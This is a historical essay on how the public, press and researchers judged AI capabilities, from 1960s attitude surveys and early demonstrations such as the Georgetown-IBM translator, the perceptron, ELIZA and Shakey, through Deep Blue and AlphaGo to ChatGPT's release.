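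He listed several of these. People believed that computers could solve any problem, and because they had heard that computers never made mistakes in arithmetic, they assumed that the answers to larger problems must be right too. Few understood that someone had to analyze the problem and write a program, so they gave the machine credit for work that people had done. Someone who believes a computer solved one problem on its own can reasonably expect it to solve the next.

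Lee's article in Datamation gives no percentages, so it shows how the beliefs were related but not how many people held each one. Some of the statements were also poor measures of belief about what machines can do, since a person could agree that computers "stagger your imagination" after seeing one print a payroll. None of the statements that Martin quotes involves a date, so the answers can't be compared with Herbert Simon's twenty-year forecast or Turing's fifty-year one. The answers do suggest that a substantial group of Americans believed the computers of 1963 had abilities that most of their builders would have said they lacked.

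### Jobs and control

Martin cites further surveys from 1971, 1981 and 1991 that show a significant number of people still regarded computers as awesome thinking machines. Newspapers had become less impressed earlier than the public. For ENIAC's twenty-fifth anniversary, in 1971, the New York Times judged that computers had been less useful than their supporters had supposed and much less harmful than their opponents had claimed.

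Surveys also recorded other worries as computers spread. In Creative Computing's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976), about a quarter of respondents thought computers took more jobs than they created, and more than a third thought computers dehumanized society to some extent. Ninety-two percent of the adults agreed that a person could not escape the computer's influence.

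The psychologist P. R. Morrison repeated Lee's study in Australia and published the results in 1983. Noble and O'Connor report in *Attitudes toward Technology as Predictors of Online Catalog Usage* that a group of fears, rather than the belief that computers are a useful tool, now accounted for the largest share of the differences between respondents. The fears were that computers would put people out of work, dehumanize them, prove unreliable and gain power over individuals' lives.

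The two studies don't establish that the public had stopped marveling at computers and begun to fear for its jobs. Lee's sample represented the American public, while Morrison's consisted of students at one Australian university. A belief can also account for most of the differences between respondents without being the most common one. If everyone had been equally afraid of losing work, that fear would have explained none of the differences. Morrison's respondents did express a good deal of concern about jobs and control, but nobody had put the same questions to similar students in 1963.

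In April 1984, Noble and O'Connor reused many of Lee's statements in a survey at the library of Morrison's university. They obtained 271 usable responses from users of the new computer catalog who chose to fill in a questionnaire on its terminals. Distrust and enthusiasm again formed separate groups. The average scores suggest that these users rejected the grander claims, such as that there is no limit to what computers can do or that computers make important decisions better than people. About 96% found the catalog acceptable, including many who distrusted computers in general. Because the respondents were volunteers already using a computer, their views may have been milder than those of people who avoided it.

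### Why the public's view differed from the experts'

Lee's study gives the best evidence for one explanation, that few people had ever used a computer. In 1963 most Americans knew computers only from newspaper stories and television, including election-night broadcasts. Among college-educated people without technical training, those who had indirect contact with computers, through work or acquaintances, were less likely to feel uneasy than those without such contact. Unease was almost absent among people who worked with the machines. The psychologist Ulric Neisser likewise found that some 60 users of a shared computer at MIT showed hardly any anxiety or tendency to treat it as a person.

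Contact with computers may not have caused all of this difference, because people who disliked computers could avoid jobs that used them. Lee doubted that unease would disappear as more people used computers. He predicted a "user explosion" among secretaries, managers and students. He was unsure how people without technical training would react to programs that adapted to them and held a conversation.

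People without such contact had to rely on comparisons. "Brain" is a convenient word for a calculating machine, but it also suggests understanding, judgment and perhaps a will. Yood thinks the metaphor both helped people make sense of computers and frightened them. Fiction had supplied similar images before any computer existed. Martin compares the ENIAC photographs with Fritz Lang's 1927 film *Metropolis*, and robots had been familiar characters for decades. Such stories plausibly affected what people believed, but none of these studies compared people who had and had not seen the films.

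Martin mostly blames journalists and presents computer builders as trying to correct them. Natale and Ballatore, in *Imagining the thinking machine*, object that this leaves out the researchers who promoted the idea themselves. They studied *Scientific American* and *New Scientist*, two magazines for scientifically educated readers in which leading AI researchers wrote for people outside their field. They gathered 1,240 articles from *Scientific American* and about 600 from *New Scientist*, covering roughly 1950 to 1975, and closely read about 100 from each.

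Writers often described machines in words borrowed from biology and psychology. In 1950 the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter suggested in Scientific American that computer engineers had copied their own brains without realizing it, and in 1955 the mathematician John Kemeny argued that we can conceive of a mechanical counterpart for every human activity. In 1971 New Scientist ran the headline "Japanese Robot Has Real Feeling" over a report about a robot with a sense of touch. Writers also often treated present failures as future achievements. A 1960 article proposed that AI might help to cure cancer, since cancer could be defined as an error in a control system, and a 1964 article stated with certainty that within twenty years a single computer would control traffic in the busier parts of cities.

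The magazines also printed plenty of criticism. In 1951 the physicist Louis Ridenour calculated that a machine as complex as a brain, built from the vacuum tubes of the time, would need a skyscraper to house it and Niagara Falls to power and cool it. Natale and Ballatore argue that such disputes kept the idea of a thinking machine alive by keeping people talking about it. They may be right, but the claim is hard to test, because if both praise and attacks strengthened the idea, almost any article would support it. They also relied on close reading and did not count examples, so their study can't show whether any of the three habits became more or less common.

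Still, their examples show that journalists did not invent the thinking machine alone. Researchers also addressed reporters directly, as when Frank Rosenblatt and the US Navy presented the perceptron, an early learning machine, in 1958. Executives went further than many researchers. In a 1961 speech, the president of Remington Rand, which sold computers, repeated a claim that one top American physicist with a powerful computer could outproduce 1,000 Russian engineers. Business customers were also disappointed. Ensmenger cites a 1968 survey in which only half of corporate computer users were convinced their investment had paid off. These customers had plenty of contact with computers, so contact alone evidently didn't keep people from expecting too much.

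### Thirty years of The New York Times

For the years after 1986, Fast and Horvitz collected New York Times paragraphs that provide a much larger body of press evidence, with counts. Three paid workers rated each paragraph on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic and marked which of fifteen hopes and concerns it expressed, such as better healthcare or the loss of human control.

Although the coverage stayed mostly optimistic, some fears became more common. The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled from its 1980s level. Worry about job losses rose sharply in the last years of the study, while hope that AI would make work easier became less common. Hope about AI in healthcare grew. Complaints that AI was progressing too slowly peaked in 1988, at the start of the second AI winter.

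These trends are less reliable than the averages for optimism. Fast and Horvitz counted a hope or concern if at least one of the three workers marked it. When they checked this rule on paragraphs about military uses, about a fifth of the marks were wrong. Requiring two workers to agree would have removed the errors but missed 41% of the real cases. Loss of control came up only 231 times in thirty years, so the figures for the early years depend on very few articles. The workers also read old articles with present-day ideas about AI, and may have seen hopes or concerns that the original readers did not.

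The subjects the newspaper covered alongside AI changed with the demonstrations of the day. Space weapons were prominent in the late 1980s, chess in the late 1990s, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, and driverless vehicles after 2010. A striking machine could therefore change what the newspaper wrote about, but the articles don't show whether it also changed what readers thought computers would be able to do.

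Fast and Horvitz's figures also cannot simply continue Martin's account from 1946. For 1956 to 1986 they had only short summaries of articles, and just 40 of these mentioned AI, the first in 1977. Another 247 mentioned robots, but in the 1950s the word usually referred to guided missiles. A search for "AI" or "robot" would miss an article about an "electronic brain". The scarcity of early results is therefore weak evidence of how much the Times wrote about thinking machines, or how hopeful its coverage was.

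Fast and Horvitz tried to check whether the Times reflected wider opinion. They trained a program on the rated paragraphs to recognize fear of losing control, then ran it on Reddit comments about AI from 2010 to 2015. The fear grew there in much the same way as in the Times. But Reddit's users are not a representative sample of the public, and they may have been discussing the same news stories. Polls from 2015 and 2016 are better evidence. According to Fast and Horvitz, these polls also found more optimism than pessimism about AI, along with growing worry about jobs and human survival. By 2026, however, far more Americans were mainly concerned than mainly excited.

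## Staged demonstrations of 1954 to 1970 and what followed

Enough records survive to compare what four early AI systems did with what people said about them. The systems are a translation program of 1954, the perceptron of 1958, the conversation program ELIZA of 1966, and the robot Shakey, which Life magazine described in 1970. IBM presented the translation program to the press, and the US Navy presented the perceptron. People typed to ELIZA themselves, while Life's readers knew Shakey only from a journalist's article.

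### The Georgetown-IBM translation program, 1954

On January 7, 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences onto punched cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed them in English. The program had a dictionary of 250 words, stems and endings, and six rules for choosing and arranging the English words. In *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, Hutchins used its builders' later accounts to reconstruct how the program worked.

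Leon Dostert, who had organized the interpreting at the Nuremberg trials, led the project at Georgetown University. He had gone to the first conference on machine translation in 1952 as a skeptic and left convinced that a small working experiment would achieve more than further theory. He and the linguist Paul Garvin selected about sixty sentences and limited the dictionary to the words they needed. Most of the sentences were about organic chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes." About a dozen were on general subjects, and newspapers preferred these because their readers could judge them.

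One of the reporters' favorite translations was "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius." Each dictionary entry contained one or two English equivalents and up to three code numbers. The first number selected a rule, and the other two were labels that the rules for neighboring entries checked.

The second Russian word in this sentence is *ugla*, "of the angle," which the program split into the stem *ugl-* and the ending *-a*. The entry for the stem listed two English equivalents, "coal" and "angle," and its rule checked the label on whatever came next. Label 221 meant the first equivalent and 222 the second. The ending *-a* carried 222, so the program chose "angle." The rule for the ending then checked the previous entry for label 23 and didn't find it, so the program translated the ending as "of" and put it in front of the noun.

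Plumb (1954), in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, told New York Times readers that the machine picked the meaning that best fitted the context. Here the context was the last letter of the same word. A Russian reader would have seen no ambiguity, since "of coal" is *uglya*. It arose only because Garvin had separated the stem from its ending.

The word *k*, near the end of the sentence, can mean "to" or "for." The program's rule chose between them by checking the label on the noun after *k*, and Garvin had given "radius" the label for "to." But two Soviet authors describing the program in 1955 pointed out that *k* means "to" after the word for "relation" and "for" after the word for "love." The choice depends on the noun before *k*, which the rule did not check.

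The verb *yavlyayetsya* shows how the program would have mistranslated some new sentences. The dictionary listed two translations, "appears" and "constitutes," and the program chose between them by a label on the preceding word. Garvin had labeled "Vladimir" for "appears" and "understanding" for "constitutes," so the program correctly printed that Vladimir appears for work late in the morning and that international understanding constitutes an important factor in politics. But the verb can also mean "is." Given a Russian sentence saying that Vladimir is the director, the program would have translated the verb as "appears." Adding "director" to the dictionary would not have helped, because the choice depended on the label on "Vladimir."

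Hutchins accepts that a larger dictionary would have let the program translate more chemistry sentences of the same few patterns, but the labels for the general sentences had been designed for those particular sentences. The selected sentences also included no questions, negatives or subordinate clauses, and the program rarely had to decide whether to add "the" or "a," which Russian lacks.

#### What the sponsors promised

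Dostert called the experiment a "Kitty Hawk" of electronic translation, after the Wright brothers' first flights, and said that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one. But he predicted in IBM's press release that within five years, perhaps three, electronic translation might well be an accomplished fact in important areas of several languages. He also told reporters that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. Cuthbert Hurd of IBM said the company would design a special translating machine, which should be ready in three to five years.

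Newspapers repeated these forecasts, often word for word. Plumb added on the Times's front page that there were no foreseeable limits to the number of words the device could store or the languages it could translate. All the reports mentioned the 250 words and six rules, so readers had some reason for caution, but few explained how the rules worked. Few mentioned the press release's warning that even this small piece of language had needed two and a half times as many computer instructions as simulating the flight of a guided missile.

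According to Hutchins, the public and many computer scientists outside the field concluded that good automatic translation was close. No poll from the time tests this claim. Other translation researchers, who knew how hard the work was, disliked learning about research from newspapers, thought the system too incomplete to show, and objected that some of the sentences were hardly translations.

#### Funding and the ALPAC report

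Dostert also got the money he wanted for more research. The earliest grant to Georgetown listed by the government's Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC, 1966) dates from June 1956, almost two and a half years after the demonstration, although Hutchins calls funding from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) the demonstration's immediate result. By 1963 the CIA had given Georgetown more than $1.5 million. Georgetown's researchers studied the 1954 program's codes for a few months and then abandoned them, so the money paid for quite different systems.

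ALPAC estimated that US agencies had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work in ten years. Its chairman, John Pierce, had doubted the claims for AI at the 1961 panel. The committee concluded that no machine had produced useful translations of general scientific text without human editing, and that there was no immediate prospect of one doing so. When Georgetown tried to produce useful translations in 1962, people had to correct them, which took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation. In one test, readers of uncorrected machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

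The committee also printed four systems' translations of the same Russian article on space biology. One system, essentially Georgetown's, translated the Russian for "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets," and the Air Force's system translated the phrase for "cells of different tissues" as "cages of different fabrics." ALPAC printed eleven sentences from the 1954 program below these samples and remarked that the 1954 sentences were more readable.

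Hutchins criticizes ALPAC's comparison of the 1954 program with later systems because the earlier one was built for a small range of sentences. His criticism is only partly fair, because ALPAC described the early text as "simple, or selected" and called such results "deceptively encouraging." Still, the comparison could suggest that the research had gone backward, when the later systems were attempting a far harder task.

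Hutchins wrote in *ALPAC* (1996) that the report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years, and that for years afterward researchers preferred not to mention an interest in the subject. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a small number of American institutions still had projects. Besides pointing to broken promises, the committee found no shortage of translators. It also calculated that machine-aided translation cost the Air Force $36 per thousand Russian words, while a government service using human translators charged $16 per thousand English words. Even people who had never expected much from the machines could have objected to paying more for a worse translation.

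### The perceptron, 1958

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, designed the perceptron to learn to recognize patterns. Rosenblatt (1958) explained the basic version in the laboratory's magazine. Light-sensitive points connect at random to a layer of "association units," and each unit adds its signal to one of two responses. The perceptron gives the response with the stronger total signal. The active units that contributed to that response then gain strength, so later pictures that activate many of the same units tend to get the same response.

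In July 1958, Rosenblatt and the Office of Naval Research, which paid for his perceptron project, presented it to reporters in Washington. No perceptron had been built yet, so Rosenblatt simulated one on the Weather Bureau's $2 million computer. The computer received 100 squares, each on the left or right side of a field, and identified the correct side for 97 of them.

Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, explains why this was an easy test. The perceptron judged similarity by how much two images overlapped, and squares on the same side of the field overlap much more often than squares on opposite sides. He adds that it could not have told squares from triangles of about the same size if both shapes had been scattered over both sides. Rosenblatt was more hopeful. He calculated that a perceptron with 100 association units for each response, trained on 100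 squares and 100 circles, would have an 85% chance of classifying a new square or circle correctly. But he also reported that an early version, left without a trainer, came to give the same response to everything.

#### What the Times reported

The New York Times reported that the Navy expected its machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence." A second article, headlined "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself" according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*, attributed predictions to Rosenblatt. He said that later perceptrons would recognize people and call out their names, and that instant translation of speech was one more step away, though a difficult one. The New Yorker called the machine the first serious rival to the human brain.

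Rosenblatt (1962) blamed the press for much of the hostility that followed. In a passage Olazaran quotes, he compared reporters to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and complained about an Oklahoma headline that called the machine the Navy's Frankenstein monster. His complaint was only partly justified, because his own 1958 article had announced the coming birth of a machine that would perceive and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control," and in 1959 he wrote that the perceptron was capable of original ideas. Marshall Yovits, who managed the project's funding for the Navy, told Olazaran that his office had welcomed the publicity because a government organization needs press releases to keep public support.

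Marvin Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert later estimated that perhaps a hundred groups of researchers began to experiment with perceptrons. Other researchers treated Rosenblatt as a showman. Minsky, who had attended the same high school as Rosenblatt, argued with him at conferences, and people in the audience remembered the arguments as great entertainment.

#### What a perceptron could not learn

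Part of this dispute was mathematical. Rosenblatt claimed that, with a suitable training method, a perceptron would learn to classify patterns after a finite number of corrections. Minsky did not believe this at first, but it proved true for any classification that some setting of its connections could produce. Minsky then began to ask which classifications no setting could produce.

Suppose, for example, that a machine should respond when exactly one of two lights is on. It adds *a* if the first light is on and *b* if the second is on, and responds when the total is greater than a threshold *t*. Either light alone must be enough, so *a* and *b* must each be greater than *t*. When both lights are off, the total is zero and the machine must not respond, so *t* cannot be negative. But then *a* + *b* is also greater than *t*, so the machine wrongly responds when both lights are on, and no amount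 of training can correct it. A network with an additional layer of units can perform the task, but researchers in the 1960s had no good general method of training one.

Minsky and Papert proved more general results of this kind in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. They also had practical motives. Minsky told Olazaran that neural network researchers were seeking money for bigger machines but did not seem to be getting anywhere. Papert admitted in 1988 that there had been "some hostility" behind the work, partly because he and Minsky thought funding was being wasted.

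*A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) disputes the account, often given in short histories, that Rosenblatt's exaggerations provoked a justified attack which ended most neural network research until the 1980s. Olazaran says that Rosenblatt and his colleagues had acknowledged their machines' limits themselves. The rival approach, which programmed computers to manipulate symbols by explicit rules, also had most of the Defense Department's AI money and better access to computers. One neural network group, at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), did not get a computer for its simulations until 1964. Olazaran argues that the symbolic approach became established as legitimate partly because people believed Minsky and Papert had proved neural networks a dead end.

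This explains why the critics had an interest in winning. But the simple machines did have the limits that Minsky and Papert proved, so perceptrons might not have made rapid progress even if the critics had left them alone. The publicity of 1958 probably increased the hostility, but researchers would have competed for money without it. Papert (1988) joked that the standard history had cast him in a fairy tale about two sister sciences.

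### ELIZA, 1966

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA in Communications of the ACM in January 1966. The program held typed conversations in English. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns patients' statements into questions. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats," the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking.

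ELIZA searched each sentence for keywords, chose the one Weizenbaum had ranked highest, and compared the sentence with patterns stored under that word. One pattern consisted of any words, then "you," any words, and "me." If someone typed "It seems that you hate me," the program matched "hate" to the gap between "you" and "me." It then inserted that word into a stored reply and printed "What makes you think I hate you." The rule would also have worked with "admire" or a meaningless word such as "blick," because it did not depend on what the inserted word meant.

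When ELIZA found no keyword, it printed a neutral remark such as "Please go on" or returned to something the user had said earlier. These replies still made it seem attentive.

People typed whatever they wanted to ELIZA at a terminal, with no ceremony or prepared sentences. The program played a therapist, which encouraged them to interpret its vague answers generously. Weizenbaum made unusually modest claims for it. He wrote that a program stops seeming magical once someone explains how it works, and that he hoped his paper would have this effect on ELIZA. But he also reported that some people had been very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human.

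In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Joseph Weizenbaum described the reactions to his program ELIZA that had alarmed him. His secretary had watched him work on the program for months and knew what it was, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. When he suggested recording users' conversations, people accused him of spying on their intimate thoughts. Some psychiatrists believed such programs could provide treatment, and in 1966 Kenneth Colby and two colleagues had suggested that a computer system could handle several hundred patients an hour. Other people thought ELIZA had solved the general problem of making computers understand language. Weizenbaum concluded that a short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people."

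His evidence did not justify so strong a conclusion. He gave anecdotes but did not report how many users reacted in these ways. In the most famous anecdote, the user may have wanted privacy, as a person writing a diary does, without believing that the program understood her. The psychiatrists' proposal is better evidence of a changed expectation, because in it they predicted what future computers could do.

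Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford, later wrote PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient. According to *Intelligence is not Artificial*, the network engineer Vint Cerf connected it to ELIZA over the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, for a conference in Washington in October 1972, so the two programs could converse. Weizenbaum became one of AI's best-known critics. He argued that people should not give computers certain human tasks, including psychotherapy, even if computers became able to do them.

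### Shakey and Life magazine, 1970

When SRI's neural network project ended, some of its researchers turned to building a robot, Shakey, using the symbolic approach favored by Rosenblatt's critics. Shakey was a wobbly stack of equipment on wheels, with a television camera, a range finder and a radio link to a large computer. It moved through rooms that its builders had furnished with large, plain blocks. When someone typed a goal, a planning program looked for a series of actions in which each made the next one possible. To push a block off a platform, for example, the robot might first have to push a ramp against the platform and roll up it. Earlier mobile machines had not worked out such plans for themselves. But Shakey was slow and depended on its simplified surroundings. The historian Daniel Crevier wrote that it could barely navigate straight corridors.

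Brad Darrach's article in Life, "Meet Shaky, the first electronic person," described a much more capable robot. As Muehlhauser recounts, Darrach wrote that Shakey, with the right equipment and some basic instructions, could travel about the moon for months without guidance from Earth, gathering rocks, making surveys and deciding for itself to lay planks across crevices. He also described it hurrying from office to office. Bertram Raphael, one of the SRI researchers, said that Darrach had never seen it do this, because the laboratory had been changing computers throughout his visit and had demonstrated nothing for him.

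Darrach also predicted that efficiency might force the Defense Department to let machines direct military policy. In the article's most famous passage, he quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being, and that a few months after it began to teach itself, its powers would be incalculable. Darrach wrote that the other researchers he consulted all agreed such a machine would come, though many found the timetable too hopeful and asked for 15 years. He mentioned skeptics but described most of them as engineers preoccupied with hardware.

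#### Did Minsky say it?

Minsky denied the quotation when it appeared and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, he said that Darrach had made it up and that he had shared John McCarthy's view that success might take between four and four hundred years. Muehlhauser could not find Minsky endorsing that range before 1981, and in 1967 Minsky had expected success within a generation, so Minsky may have been attributing a later opinion to his younger self.

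Darrach misspelled the robot's name throughout the article and called Alan Turing "Ronald." SRI's researchers complained that other quotations in it were imaginary or badly out of context. Minsky may have said something similar in conversation, but a disputed sentence from such an unreliable article is poor evidence of what he expected. The "15 years" that Darrach attributed to Minsky's colleagues is poor evidence for the same reason. Later writers who quote Minsky's supposed forecast as typical of AI researchers in 1970 rely on Darrach for both the forecast and the other researchers' partial agreement.

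The article does not seem to have hurt SRI. Charles Rosen, who had worked on both the neural networks and the robot, told Olazaran that the article contained some good material and much rubbish. He also said it had brought the group "a lot of notoriety." Olazaran thinks it helped the group get funding, although he gives no figures. The Shakey project ended in 1972, with the robot still confined to its prepared rooms.

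### Who exaggerated

Journalists deserve most of the blame for the exaggerated expectations of Shakey, but much less for those of the translation program. In 1954 the deadlines came from Dostert and IBM, and reporters mostly copied them. Earl Ubell of the New York Herald Tribune went further, telling readers that the machine would eventually understand a sentence about a woman who "taxied her plane on the apron" and then went home to do housework. Hutchins found this prediction in no other newspaper and suspects it was Ubell's own. The press was sometimes more cautious than the researchers. A week after the demonstration, the Christian Science Monitor asked in an editorial whether the translations would be as stiff as the starch in one of the sample sentences.

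Exaggeration about the perceptron is harder to attribute to one group, because Rosenblatt, the Navy and the newspapers all made large claims and all benefited from the attention. With ELIZA, most of the exaggeration came from users and some psychiatrists. Weizenbaum had published an explanation of the method, but people could use the program without reading it.

The exaggerations also differed in whether they concerned existing systems or future ones. Dostert described his small program accurately but was wrong about how quickly it would lead to a large one. Some of ELIZA's users were wrong about what the program was doing. Darrach was wrong about both the existing robot and, if his quotations are accurate, the next fifteen years. An honest account of a system's limits can correct a false belief about what it does now, but it would not have corrected Dostert's forecast, because he already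 knew the limits and thought he could soon remove them.

None of the builders faked a result. Hutchins contrasts the Georgetown program with a 1961 demonstration at a conference in Teddington, England. There, a company founded by Ariadne Lukjanow, who had left the Georgetown project, showed excellent translations from the newspaper Pravda but refused every request to try other Russian texts. Hutchins considers this a clear case of deception. The reporters in 1954 could also have asked to try other text, and a single sentence of their own would probably have shown them how little the program could translate.

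## Contests, public releases and proofs, 1997 to 2026

The builders of early systems mostly chose what their audiences saw. Later builders had less control in four cases: two matches against human champions, the release of ChatGPT, and the publication of OpenAI's mathematical proofs.

A demonstration can reveal a new ability or make more people aware of an old one. Specialists who already know what a system can do learn little from seeing it on television, but everyone else may have good reason to revise their expectations.

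### Deep Blue against Kasparov, 1997

In 1957 Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Others were more cautious. In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess champion, bet John McCarthy, and later several other AI researchers, that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978. By then programs had chess ratings, calculated from their results in the same way as human players' ratings, and these rose fairly steadily as computers became faster. In 1990 the inventor Ray Kurzweil extended this trend and predicted that a computer would beat the best human players by 2000.

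In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence. He thought such a program might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry.

Deep Blue first played Garry Kasparov in February 1996. It won the opening game but lost the match 4–2. IBM's engineers made it faster, grandmasters helped them improve how it evaluated positions, and in May 1997 it won a six-game rematch 3½–2½. It searched through possible sequences of moves and replies, scored the positions they led to, and chose the move that left it best off. It could evaluate 200 million positions a second, according to Quanta Magazine's *Can Computers Be Mathematicians?* (2022), using chess knowledge that its programmers had built in. None of this would have helped it hold a conversation or even play checkers.

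The ability behind the victory had grown gradually and in public. Deep Thought, an earlier machine by some of the same engineers, had beaten the grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament game in 1988. Kurzweil's forecast was off by only three years because chess had a numerical scale on which anyone could follow the machines' progress. General intelligence had no such scale, so the people who had forecast chess well had no comparable way to forecast AI as a whole.

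Some AI researchers were also unimpressed because they thought engineers had concentrated on winning, and computer chess no longer taught researchers much about intelligence. McCarthy had long compared chess to the fruit fly, which geneticists study because it is convenient and the results apply to other animals. In Science in 1997, he complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding racing flies.

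There is little evidence of how the match affected expectations. The steep rise in the New York Times's AI coverage came twelve years later, and no known survey asked experts about human-level AI in the 1990s, so nobody can compare their timelines before and after the match. The available evidence shows no lasting change in expectations, but it does not rule one out.

#### The habit of redefining intelligence

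After Deep Blue won its first game in 1996, Hofstadter changed his mind about chess more than about machines. "I used to think chess required thought," he told the New York Times. He now believed a computer could play chess without deep thinking, much as an airplane flies without flapping its wings.

Once a machine can do a task, people stop regarding the task as a sign of intelligence, which researchers call the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler turned this into a definition of intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet, which would mean that machines can never be intelligent.

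AI researchers often complain that the habit is unfair, but Hofstadter had reasonable grounds for changing his mind. People who play chess brilliantly can also learn languages and plan journeys, so it was natural to suppose that chess depended on abilities with wider uses. His forecast had assumed that brilliant chess required general intelligence, but Deep Blue showed that a machine could play as well as those people without it.

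If someone says that machines don't really think, and withdraws each test when a machine passes it, no demonstration can count against his belief. It helps to ask what he said in advance, because a person who never named a test hasn't learned much from seeing a machine pass one. Even someone who was right to conclude that Deep Blue didn't think could also have learned from it that steady improvement on a measurable task tends to continue past the human champion. People who concentrated on the definition of intelligence could easily miss that.

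### AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, 2016

When Deep Blue won, many people named Go as the game that would show what computers lacked. A Go player has around 250 legal moves in a typical position, compared with about 35 in chess, and it is much harder to write rules for judging who is winning. The astrophysicist and Go player Piet Hut told the New York Times in 1997 that it might be a hundred years or even longer before a computer beat people at Go.

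Specialists' expectations had shortened well before AlphaGo. From 2006, Go programs judged a position by playing out many partly random games from it, and in 2013 Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone beat a professional who had given it four extra stones at the start. Coulom told Wired in 2014 that winning without extra stones might take ten more years, though he said he didn't like making predictions. AlphaGo did it about eight years sooner than that.

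DeepMind, a London company that Google owned, built AlphaGo around neural networks, including one that suggested promising moves and another that estimated the chance of winning from a position. They learned from expert games and then from games the program played against itself, so nobody had to write down what makes a position good. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. DeepMind kept the result private until it published a paper in Nature in January 2016.

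Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, expected to beat AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1. His confidence was reasonable given the evidence he had. Fan Hui, whom AlphaGo had beaten in October 2015, ranked far below him, and professionals who studied those games found weak moves by the program. But AlphaGo continued to train during the five months before the match in Seoul in March 2016, which it won by four games to one.

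Two moves became famous. In the second game, AlphaGo played a move that it calculated a human player would have about a one in 10,000 chance of making, and commentators at first thought it was a mistake. In the fourth game, Lee played an unexpected move, after which AlphaGo played badly and lost. The audience therefore saw a serious failure as well as the victories, whereas a staged demonstration would probably have hidden the failure.

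AlphaGo revealed more new ability than Deep Blue did, because the best public programs of 2014 still needed a handicap against professionals and outsiders could not follow DeepMind's progress in the months before the match. Its method also gave people a better reason to expect advances elsewhere, since learning from examples and practice can work for tasks whose rules nobody knows how to write. But AlphaGo could easily play millions of practice games, each with a definite winner, and most work does not offer those conditions.

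#### What governments did

On March 17, two days after the last game, South Korea's government announced that it would spend one trillion won, or about $860 million, on AI research over five years. President Park Geun-hye said the country was fortunate that the "AlphaGo shock" had taught it the importance of AI before it was too late. Because the president named the match as the reason, this is unusually direct evidence that a demonstration affected a government, but it doesn't show how much of the spending the match caused. Planning for a five-year program must have begun before the match ended, and Nature reported at the time that it was unclear whether the money was new.

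The story about China is more popular but less certain. As it is usually told, AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017, and the Chinese government responded two months later with a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, the investor Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment," after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957.

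The Chinese government had already listed AI among the priorities of its "Internet Plus" plan in July 2015, before AlphaGo had beaten any professional. Lee Sedol's defeat in 2016 may well have increased officials' interest in a policy they were already pursuing. Two professors who had advised the government on AI told the New York Times in 2017 that the defeat had made a deep impression on politicians. Ke Jie's defeat came too late to have inspired the national plan of July 2017, and few people in China could watch it live because the authorities restricted the broadcasts.

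Curran, Sun and Hong compared 27 Chinese and 30 American newspaper articles about AlphaGo's 2016 match and found that the Chinese articles more often presented AlphaGo as no threat (summarized in Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). With so few articles, the comparison is only suggestive. It also measures whether journalists found the machine frightening, not what they expected machines to do next.

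### ChatGPT, 2022

Specialists had been able to use similar language models for more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. OpenAI began offering GPT-3 to selected developers in June 2020 and dropped the waiting list in November 2021. GPT-3 continued whatever text it was given, so to get an answer, users often had to write text that the answer was likely to follow. Most people did not know that they could get answers this way, and had no reason to open a developer account to find out.

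OpenAI trained ChatGPT's model, a successor to GPT-3, to hold a conversation, with people rating its answers. The training made it follow requests more reliably and allowed it to use a correction from the previous message. But the larger change for the public was that anyone could open a web page and ask a question in ordinary language for free. People brought their own homework, letters and computer programs, so they could judge the results on tasks they understood, and they could post striking answers online for others to see.

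OpenAI did not expect much from ChatGPT, which it called a research preview. The Atlantic later reported that when employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, the highest guess was 100,000. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced a million users after five days. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated from web traffic that 100 million people used it in January 2023. The employees had known what the model could do but had badly underestimated how many people would want to use it.

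McKelvey, Redden and colleagues (2024), in *(Un)stable diffusions*, describe such launches as strategic spectacles that let the public play with a technology. They doubt that this amounts to real participation, because people can try the product but have no say in its development. They also quote Altman's admission that these systems are "impressive but not robust." He explained that users are impressed by the first demonstration but see the weaknesses after a hundred uses. An open release allows those hundred uses, but people who stop early are left with their first impression.

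#### Before and after

Usage figures show curiosity, but people may try a chatbot without changing their beliefs about the future. Press studies offer slightly better evidence of such beliefs. Sanguinetti and Palomo, whose work Brauner and colleagues also summarize, compared newspaper headlines from before and after the launch to measure anxiety about AI, particularly its portrayal as an opaque force beyond human control. Coverage of AI increased and became more negative, especially in regional newspapers.

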